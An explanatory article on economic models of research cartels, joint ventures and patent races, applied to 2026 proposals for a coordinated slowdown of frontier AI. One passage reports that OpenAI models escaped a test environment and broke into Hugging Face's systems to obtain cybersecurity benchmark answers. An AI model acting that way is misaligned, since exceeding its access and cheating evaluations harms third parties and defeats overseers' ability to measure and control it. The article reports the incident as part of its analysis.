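# Research Joint Ventures and Research Cartels as Models for Coordinated AI Restraint

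## Agreements on research and the AI slowdown proposals of 2026

Firms that compete for customers sometimes cooperate on research by pooling their findings, agreeing on how much each will spend, or both. Economists have studied these arrangements since the 1980s, largely to work out when governments should permit them, and competition law usually restricts them less than agreements on price. The subject became relevant to artificial intelligence in 2026, when several frontier developers (companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) proposed to slow their research together, and some began to cooperate on safety.

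A restraint agreement is an agreement among AI developers to slow capability research or limit the release of more capable models. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes systems of a given capability less likely to cause harm. The two overlap in practice, which makes it harder to slow one and spread the other.

### Price cartels and research agreements

A price cartel is a group of sellers who agree to charge more than competition would let them. To keep the price up, they have to sell less. Suppose two bakeries supply all the bread to a town's cafés. A crate costs $10 to bake, and it sells for $100 minus $1 for every crate the two bakeries together put on sale that day. If each owner chooses an output taking the other's as given, each bakes 30 crates, the price is $40, and each bakery makes a profit of $900 a day. If the owners agree to act as one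 seller, they cut the total from 60 crates to 45, the price rises to $55, and each bakery's daily profit rises to $1,012.50.

The owners gain $225 a day between them, while the cafés lose $787.50, three and a half times as much. The cafés pay an extra $15 on each of the 45 crates they still buy and lose the benefit of the 15 crates they no longer buy. The bread is no better or cheaper to bake.

US antitrust law condemns agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output under a per se rule, meaning without any inquiry into their effects. Most other agreements between competitors fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh harms against benefits. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, since rivals would be promising one another to hold back new products.

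The bakery arithmetic fits research less neatly, partly because rivals can copy the results. Suppose one bakery could spend $10,000 to develop a baking method that saves it $8,000 in fuel, and the other bakery would soon copy the method and save $8,000 too. The first owner wouldn't spend the money alone, but the two owners deciding together would, because they would save $16,000 between them. The spillover rate is the share of one firm's research gain that reaches a rival for free. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 1 in this example. When the rate is high, competing firms do too little research, and an agreement can increase the amount they do.

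Rivals also duplicate each other's work. Two bakeries with closed kitchens both pay for the same failed experiments, and a common record would save one of them the expense. (Not all duplication is waste: two separate attempts at a hard problem are likelier to succeed than one.)

Competition can also produce too much research. Suppose the first of two bakeries to perfect a recipe gets a patent worth $100,000 and the other gets nothing. With equal budgets, each has an even chance. An owner who spends another $30,000 to raise that chance to 90% adds $40,000 to their expected winnings, so the spending is worthwhile. But that $40,000 comes out of the other owner's expected winnings, and the recipe may arrive hardly any sooner. The other owner has the same reason to spend. If both do, their chances are even again and together they are $60,000 poorer. An agreement to spend less would make both owners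 richer and might do the cafés little harm.

An agreement on price works against the buyer, while an agreement on research can raise or lower the amount of research, and either change can be good or bad for everyone else. Economists have usually feared that research agreements will lead firms to do less research, but the people proposing an AI slowdown want less capability research. Their case has to rest on waste in the race, or on dangers that capability research creates for people outside the companies.

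### The four arrangements

Economists sort research agreements by two choices: who sets the budgets, and who sees the findings.

| Arrangement | Research budgets | Findings | The two bakeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | Each firm sets its own | Each firm keeps its own, apart from leaks | Each owner tests recipes in a closed kitchen and spends whatever seems worthwhile |
| Research cartel | The firms set them jointly, to maximise joint profit | Each firm keeps its own, apart from leaks | The owners agree that each will spend $5,000 a year on test baking, and keep their recipes secret |
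| Competitive joint venture | Each firm sets its own | The firms share everything | Each owner spends freely but writes every result in a notebook that both can read |
| Cartelised joint venture | The firms set them jointly, to maximise joint profit | The firms share everything | The owners keep the common notebook and also agree on both budgets |

In all four cases, the bakeries still compete for the cafés' business. The term "research cartel" is a little misleading, because its members do not fix prices, and with enough leakage they spend more on research than independent rivals would.

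### The proposals of June to September 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter calling on all AI developers to stop large training runs for six months. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures but, as Felstead recounts, no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. In 2026 the developers themselves took up the idea of a voluntary pause.

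Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the first proposal. On 4 June its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. The essay disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (a figure the company thought almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity). Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to verify that developers worldwide had really slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

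That statement expresses an expectation that depends on two conditions nobody could then meet. Anthropic acknowledged that several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carried on in secret could inherit the lead. The company's only immediate commitment was to research verification and organise conversations about it. It noted that one developer could pause alone at once, but thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who was in front.

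On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was evaluating them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. A developer can therefore pause on its own after a serious enough incident, but it might not stay paused while its rivals kept training.

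A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists signatories including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

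Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury on 9 September for the Trump administration's response to these proposals: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Three days later, Amodei (2026) published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build it, and a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would now greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what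 their developers intend.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. The second step is the restraint agreement itself, which he said would require companies to work together and, for some forms of coordination, the government's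 help. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The replies came the same day. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described the result as three chief executives publicly calling for a global slowdown. That captures the mood, but their commitments were much narrower. Altman's post, which Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea. Its only commitment was "we will do the same", with no date and no limit on research. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied only "Dario is right", according to Constantin. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), which reports no specific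 commitment from him. By the end of 12 September, two developers had promised to admit evaluators, but none had promised to slow down. Six days later, a group of subscribers sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

At a briefing in Washington in mid-September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, so the work began before Amodei's essay. Kitson (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, adds that Lehane compared the collaboration to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades.

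Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he asked for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a step that a White House accord had meanwhile urged the whole industry to take. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a noticeably narrower position than the Institute's conditional offer of June. Anyone drafting terms for these companies can expect them to discuss a slower pace but resist a halt.

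### Limiting capability research and sharing safety research

The word "pacing" covers two kinds of cooperation that the economics treats quite differently.

A limit on capability research most closely resembles a research cartel, because the developers keep separate laboratories and their own secrets but decide together how fast to go. This should worry anyone designing such a limit, since a research cartel sets its budgets to maximise joint profit, and that may require more research. If developers copy one another's advances quickly, each one currently holds back somewhat, knowing that rivals will share the benefit. Setting budgets together removes that reason for holding back. Cooperation slows research only where the race to be first affects spending more than copying does. Because cooperation alone may not produce restraint, an agreement needs a ceiling below the level of research that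 would maximise the members' joint profit, and every member will then have some reason to break it.

Sharing safety research is closer to a competitive joint venture limited to one kind of finding. No member has to give up a training run, and a member that shares nothing gains no lead in capability by withholding its results. But a developer that can read its rivals' safety results has less reason to fund its own safety research. A method that makes models more reliable may also let a company release a stronger model earlier, so sharing it could speed up the development that a slowdown agreement is meant to slow. Safety can also be a selling point, and Amodei has long wanted to make it "something on which AI companies compete", in what he calls a race to the top. He expects companies to publish their safety methods and rivals to adopt them, but a company that wins customers or recruits by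 being safer gives up part of that advantage whenever it shares.

The difference also helps to explain why the two companies seemed to disagree about the law. Amodei, who wanted limits on the rate of progress, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman, who had promised embedded evaluators and whose company was already cooperating on safety, saw no need to wait for one. Embedded evaluators are a means of checking, not a limit or a pool of findings, and they would be useful to a restraint agreement only once there was a limit to check.

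Someone who has to design such an agreement, or judge one, needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How hard are the developers racing, and how much does the pressure ease if each of them believes that a catastrophe would strike them all? If there is little racing, there is little waste for an agreement to remove.
2. How much of one developer's progress reaches the others for nothing? On this depends whether joint decisions would slow capability research or speed it up.
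3. What should the members pool: findings, budgets or both? And which safety findings can they share without advancing capability research?
4. What would make a limit hold? Anthropic named the minimum terms for a pause: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Members also need some way to detect a rival that trains in secret.
5. Will companies that cooperate on research begin to cooperate on prices? If so, customers could end up paying for the agreement in the way the cafés paid for the bakeries' cartel.
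6. What does competition law allow? This has to come after the others because the answer depends on the terms, and it may send the designer back to change them. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection, the features that might make a pause work, are also the ones that would prove to a court that the competitors had an agreement.

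## Measuring how hard a winner-take-all race pushes each firm

The two bakery owners who raced for a patent each spent an extra $30,000 and ended up with the same even chance as before. How much firms overspend depends on the prize, the number of rivals, what the loser gets and how steeply costs rise with speed. Economists began to calculate this overspending around 1980 with models of patent races. The same models give a rough idea of how much an agreement would slow a race and how much each member would gain by breaking it.

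### The patent-race model

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled several identical firms racing to make the same discovery, with the whole prize going to the first to succeed. Each firm's spending determines its hazard rate, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 2 a year would take six months on average to make the discovery alone. The hazard rates of firms working separately add up, so with two such firms, the first success comes after three months on average.

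A firm with discovery rate x, whose rivals have a combined rate of a, wins with probability x/(x + a). Spending more raises x, which brings the discovery sooner and makes the firm more likely to win. The firms as a group gain only from the earlier discovery, because any increase in one firm's chance of winning reduces its rivals' combined chance by the same amount. A firm that sets its own budget ignores that loss. Loury showed that, for any given number of firms, each one spends more than would be best for the group.

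In Loury's model, firms pay for their research once, at the start. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) has them pay as they go and stop as soon as any firm succeeds, which reverses one of Loury's main results. With a one-off cost, each firm spends less as rivals enter, because the money is gone whatever happens and the firm is less likely to earn it back. Each firm spends more when the cost is ongoing, because an extra rival makes staying in the race less valuable and so increases how much better off a firm would be if it won.

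The table gives an example with a prize of 10 and an interest rate of 10% a year. A hazard rate of x costs x²/2, which the firm pays either once or every year. (The levels in the two halves aren't comparable, since one bill recurs.)

| Firms | One-off cost: rate of each firm | One-off cost: combined rate | Running cost: rate of each firm | Running cost: combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 6.70 | 13.40 |
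| 3 | 1.48 | 4.45 | 8.01 | 24.03 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 5.44 | 8.58 | 34.30 |

Adding firms makes the discovery come sooner in both cases. With a running cost, this is both because there are more laboratories and because each one works faster.

AI developers have both one-off and running costs. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. These commitments resemble Loury's one-off payment, but a developer can use the same chips for something else. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, so every month of capability research costs it revenue it could have earned from customers. Lee and Wilde's running cost therefore seems a better fit for the decision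 that a restraint agreement would govern.

### A race between two firms

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, give the two-firm version of Lee and Wilde's race. Call the prize W, the interest rate r, one firm's hazard rate x, its rival's y, and the firm's yearly research cost c(x). The value to the firm of being in the race, V, satisfies

rV = −c(x) + x(W − V) − yV

On the left is the yearly return an investor would want on something worth V. On the right, the firm pays its research bill, gains W − V if it wins (which happens at rate x), and loses V if the rival wins (at rate y). Solving for V gives

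V = (xW − c(x)) / (r + x + y)

The firm chooses the x that makes V largest, taking y as given. That happens where the cost of a little more speed equals the gain from winning:

c′(x) = W − V

Now take the numbers from the table: W = 10, r = 0.1 and c(x) = x²/2, so that c′(x) = x. The firms are identical, so y = x, and the condition becomes x = 10 − V. Putting V = 10 − x into the formula for V gives

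(10 − x)(0.1 + 2x) = 10x − x²/2

1.5x² − 9.9x − 1 = 0

x ≈ 6.70 and V ≈ 3.30

Suppose instead that the firms form a research cartel and choose one rate for both. They now look for the x that makes (10x − x²/2)/(0.1 + 2x) largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 10 − 2V

x² + 0.1x − 1 = 0

x ≈ 0.95 and V ≈ 4.52

The cartel moves at about one-seventh the speed of the racing firms, and each member is 37% better off. The whole difference comes from one term: a racing firm sets its speed at 10 − V because it gives up only its own place in the race when it wins, while the cartel sets the speed at 10 − 2V because a win by either firm also ends the other's place.

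If rates are measured per year, the racing firms make the discovery after 27 days on average, and the cartel makes it after a little over six months. Getting the prize earlier raises its present value by 0.43, from 9.50 to 9.93. For that gain, the racing firms together spend 3.33 on research, compared with the cartel's 0.45.

The same formulas show how strong the temptation to cheat is. If one firm keeps to the agreed 0.95, the other does best at 3.65. The cheat's position is then worth 6.35, up from 4.52 under the agreement. The firm that kept its word wins only about one time in five, and its position is worth 1.93, well below the 3.30 it would have had in an open race. Grossman and Shapiro found that in this kind of race a firm always responds to a faster rival by speeding up, and to a slower one by slowing down. That is why the cheat goes at 3.65 rather than the open-race speed of 6.70.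 One firm's restraint therefore slows the other somewhat, but leaves the restrained firm much worse off.

### When a slower race is worse for the public

The cartel's speed is best for its members, but it is best for everyone only if nobody outside the two firms gains or loses from the discovery. Grossman and Shapiro attach the same condition to their finding that races waste resources.

Usually outsiders gain. If the discovery is worth S to everybody together, including the firms, the best rate for two laboratories solves

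x² + 0.1x = 0.1S

When S is 10, the same as the prize, this gives the cartel's speed of 0.95. When S is 100, it gives 3.11, more than three times the cartel's speed but less than half the racing speed of 6.70. The racing speed would be right if S were about 456, or 46 times the prize.

One estimate of the ratio of public value to prize is close to 46. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports a calculation by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in postwar American business captured about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations, which makes the public value about 45 times the prize. At that ratio, the two firms would race at almost exactly the right speed, and a cartel would do a lot of harm by slowing them to a seventh of it. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here. If the interest rate is 5%, the firms race at 6.68, hardly any slower, but the best rate for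 the public falls to 4.74 because waiting does less harm, so the race is again too fast.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) conclude that competition in research increases innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level", while competition in the existing product market reduces it compared with monopoly. A market can therefore spend too little or too much on research, depending on where firms compete. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also conclude that competing firms may research too fast while taking too few risks.

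Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competing firms crowd into the research problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon, even when those problems are also the most valuable to society. An agreement that moved some researchers from the most lucrative problems to neglected ones could therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce total research.

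Showing that AI developers are racing therefore isn't enough to show that they should slow down. Someone who expects AI's cures and cheaper goods to be worth 45 times what the developers earn from them, and who sees little danger, could accept the whole patent-race analysis and still oppose a slowdown.

### How a lead changes the race

In the models so far, past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of success, so a firm that has done research for five years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a newcomer with the same budget. Real research builds on earlier work, so one firm can be ahead of the others. Economists have disagreed about how firms behave when that happens.

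At one extreme, a tiny lead decides the race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, considered two firms that can't vary how hard they work and whose chance of success grows with the time they have spent on research. If both would lose money by carrying on until one succeeded, an arbitrarily small head start keeps the other firm out. Christopher Harris and John Vickers got a similar result in 1985 for races that involve no luck. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares the leader to a sailing boat that blocks the wind of the boats behind it, so it doesn't need to put up more sail. If AI worked like this, the wasteful part of the race would be short, and an agreement would prevent little waste.

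Firms that fall behind stay in the race because luck may let them catch up. Grossman and Shapiro analysed a race with two stages of equal difficulty, in which the first firm to finish both gets the prize. They proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both work hardest when they are level in the final stage. With the numbers used above for each stage, both firms start at a rate of 3.58. When one completes the first stage, it speeds up to 3.91 and the other slows to 2.51. The leader wins about four times in five. But if the follower catches up before the end, both jump to 6.70, because the old leader now has more to lose and the old follower has more to win.

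An agreement would therefore save its members most when they are level and close to the finish. Grossman and Shapiro add that firms generally gain most from cooperating when the prize is large and speeding up research costs little, because competition would otherwise be fierce.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, disputed the idea that followers ease off. In his model, a firm's chance of success at any moment depends on both its current effort and its accumulated knowledge. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can rely on it and reduce its effort, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. His best example is the sequencing of the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered as a challenger in 1998, the public Human Genome Project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. When each advance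 makes the next one easier, the leader may work harder than the follower early on, but in Doraszelski's simulations the follower still works harder later.

Laboratory experiments, in which volunteers play the firms for money, have given mixed results. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players behaved much as Grossman and Shapiro would expect: tied players made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. In *Racing with uncertainty*, which tested Harris and Vickers' later model that includes luck, leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew.

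### Is frontier AI winner-take-all?

The public rankings of 2026 look more like Doraszelski's long contest than a race that a small lead can settle. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its index, which gave 58 points to Claude Opus 5.5, 57 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and only 50 to Google's best model. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reports that Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead in the first week of November with 60 points, one more than Opus 5.5.

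Gemini 4 Carbon also led on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives the scores for 16 to 22 November. Google had the top three places, the first with 1,527 points. Meta was fourth with 1,511, and Anthropic's best model was seventh with 1,503. On the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer the top model to Anthropic's only about 53% of the time. These votes measure what users like, which can differ from what the models can do, and Souissi notes that OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than in such votes. No company's lead looks decisive on either measure.

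However, the rankings cover only models that the companies have released. A company with a large lead in unreleased models could therefore appear level with its rivals.

Revenue isn't going to a single winner. Parekh put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $81 billion in late November and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Cheaper imitators threaten both. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but nobody used it for economically valuable work. They judged that by August 2026, open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They describe a growing worry that models will become a commodity, with thin margins for everyone. The size of the imitators' lag depends on the test, though. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in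 October, the gap between the best model and the best open one went from 3 points to 12.

Doraszelski's model allows for a second-place prize, which is easy to add to the two-firm example. If the total prize stays at 10, the racing speed falls fast as the loser's share rises. The cartel's choice stays at 0.95 because its members care only about the total.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Racing rate of each firm | Compared with the cartel's 0.95 |
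|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.70 | 7.0 times as fast |
| 8 | 2 | 4.06 | 4.3 times as fast |
| 6 | 4 | 1.53 | 1.6 times as fast |
| 5 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.6 times as fast |

In the last row, each firm would rather let the other do the research, as happens when rivals can copy everything, so a cartel would speed up research. A cartel's effect on research reverses when the winner gets about 55% of the total. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue is about 54%.

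Anthropic and OpenAI could still be racing, because today's revenue comes from discoveries they have already made, while their spending depends on how they expect the revenue from the next ones to be split. Their commitments to buy computing power come to about eleven times their current annual revenue, so they clearly expect a much larger prize. But a big market shared by several companies could justify those commitments just as well as a winner-take-all race. The companies' own forecasts of what they would earn if they came second would be better evidence than either figure, and a designer who can get them should start there.

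The best argument that the next prize will be different is that AI is starting to do AI research. If better models speed up the work on their successors, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Anthropic raised a similar concern when it warned that a developer that secretly kept working during a pause could take the lead.

Gan's model includes this feedback, although Gan doesn't claim that it makes a lead permanent. The model follows developers from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's worked scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed, and the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Capability is measured from 0 to 1, and developers cover the second half of the scale in the last three months.

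If two developers follow that path one month apart, the gap between them is about 0.01 on the capability scale after the first month and 0.25 by the time the leader finishes. The follower still finishes only one month after the leader, so automated research on its own greatly widens the lead in capability but doesn't lengthen it in time.

A month's lead would become permanent only if the leader used that month to shut the follower out, perhaps by buying up scarce chips or by using its better model against its rival. Gan assumes a much smaller advantage. Half the commercial value is open to contest, and with three developers, a month's lead raises the leader's chance of winning it from 33% to about 35%. Gan chose that figure to make the developers in the model race at an assumed speed, so it isn't evidence about the real companies.

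The record so far is some evidence against a permanent lead. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in May, and Google still overtook the company in November. But people were still directing the research at both companies, and a few months can't show whether a lead would last once they no longer did. A developer that believes the final month will decide everything has reason to race at something like the 6.70 in the top row of the table, even if the belief is wrong.

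## Adding a shared risk of catastrophe to the race

In an ordinary patent race, the worst that can happen to a firm is that a rival wins, but an AI system that escaped human control could ruin the winner and the losers alike. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) includes this danger in a model of an AI race. Each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first can lead teams to give up a lot. More recent models show how much faster rivals go than they would if they chose their speed together.

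### The hazard externality

Suppose three developers each have a business worth $300 billion, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three businesses. One developer can launch a model early, which would earn it $5 billion but add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The added risk costs that developer an expected $3 billion, so it launches. If the three had decided together, they would have refused, because the risk costs them an expected $9 billion in total and most of the $5 billion comes from customers taken from the other two.

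Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that a developer doesn't take into account. This externality gives a research cartel a reason to slow down that doesn't exist in an ordinary patent race, where slowing down only saves money. Even the cartel ignores most of the danger, because it counts only its members' losses.

### Racing against a common rule

Gan's model has three developers, each of which devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A capable AI model is dangerous for as long as it runs, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, so a developer that takes longer to reach a given level of capability knows more about safety when it gets there.

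Each developer tries to maximise

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

Here H is the cumulative hazard from all three developers' research, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the month in which the developer finishes, and r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. B is what the developer's business is worth regardless of who leads the market, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning that prize.

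Gan takes two crucial numbers, both based on judgment, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, a full-speed takeoff (the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists) lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the value of a head start to match that assumption.

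A developer that alone takes an extra month loses 0.25% of its payoff to the delay itself. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its payoff by another 2.5%. The extra month reduces only the third of the hazard that comes from this developer's own research. To make up for the 2.75% loss, the month must therefore be good enough to cut the total hazard by 8.25% if all three developers took it. Under a common rule, all three do take it and none falls behind, so they accept any month that cuts the hazard by at least 0.25%.

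The table separates the two forces. In the second row, each developer counts all the harm its own research does, and in the third, there is no prize for speed.

| What developers weigh | Hazard cut they require for a month's delay | Computing power on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: a third of the harm, and the prize | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
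| All of the harm, and the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A third of the harm, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The prize looks like the main cause if it is removed first, since that closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, but removing the externality first closes 42 points by itself. The two effects multiply because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs three times as large a cut in the hazard to offset each reason it has to hurry, including the prize.

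The 69-month figure depends on Gan's assumption that the developers' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. The common rule nearly stops capability research by holding it to 0.06% of computing power, and without that growth the developers would not finish. After 69 months they have nearly 2,900 times as much computing power, so 0.06% of it is more than all they had at the start. Investors might not pay for that growth if the models hardly improved. A rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months is closer to what Amodei has proposed. Under that rule, capability research gets 7.7% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

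One developer acting alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

Safety work can also encourage developers to move faster, which cancels some of its benefit. If safety research taught developers 25% more each month, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But each developer would have less to fear from speed, so research would rise to 61% of computing power and the risk would fall only to 66%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

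### More developers, or no secrets

In Gan's model, each developer puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. The last figure is the maximum, since the remaining 5% is reserved for safety. Each additional developer reduces the share of the danger that the others count as their own and gives them another rival to take customers from. These figures assume that a new developer doesn't in itself make the industry more dangerous. If every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

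Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. As the number of firms grows, each shifts money towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of AGI to them is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out, so they lose little by staying in and hoping to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

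The effect of restricting computing power depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are fewer firms, giving each of them more resources makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on chips could therefore backfire in an industry with only a handful of developers.

The two models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to caution, the others should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of three developers slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times B, the value of a business that doesn't win. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline the prize is exactly three times B, so a developer considering a modest unilateral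 slowdown has little reason to expect a particular response.

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately, so that all three worked from the same frontier. A developer that did more research would move its rivals forward as much as itself, so it couldn't gain a lead. Its research would also make every developer's models more dangerous, so its share of the harm would match its share of the benefit from finishing sooner. Each developer would therefore choose the speed set by the common rule, even without an agreement about speed.

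This result is striking for an arrangement that resembles a competitive joint venture, but it depends on developers publishing all their findings immediately. A developer that delays publication by a few months gets a head start of that length, and one that keeps some findings private has a reason to race again. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

### How far the results move

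Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The table changes them one at a time and leaves the rest of the contest for the prize unchanged.

| Assumption | Computing power on capability research in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value, not half | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| Prize is three-quarters of the industry's value | 95% | 81% | 6% |
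| A head start counts for half as much | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| A head start counts for twice as much | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Takeoff takes 12 months at full speed | 95% | 79% | 8% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 33% | 66% | 4% |
| Safety research teaches 25% less each month | 95% | 89% | 7% |

Halving the prize, or making customers half as responsive to who arrives first, cuts capability research in the race by more than four-fifths but barely changes the risk under a common rule. The model is therefore a poor guide to how fast developers would go without a binding rule, though its estimate of how safe such a rule could be is fairly stable.

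All the rows assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed when safety research is as productive as in the baseline. Gan also tests a starting risk of 25%. A racing developer then requires a hazard cut 7 times as large as the one required under a common rule, down from 33 times, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 4%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, developers would go faster than Gan's assumed full speed even with no prize to win, because the danger is too small to outweigh their impatience. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

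The most important assumption is that waiting makes people safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slower developers would just run dangerous models for longer, and in Gan's model even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. A restraint agreement therefore needs a credible plan for using the extra time.

### When a shared loss deters nobody

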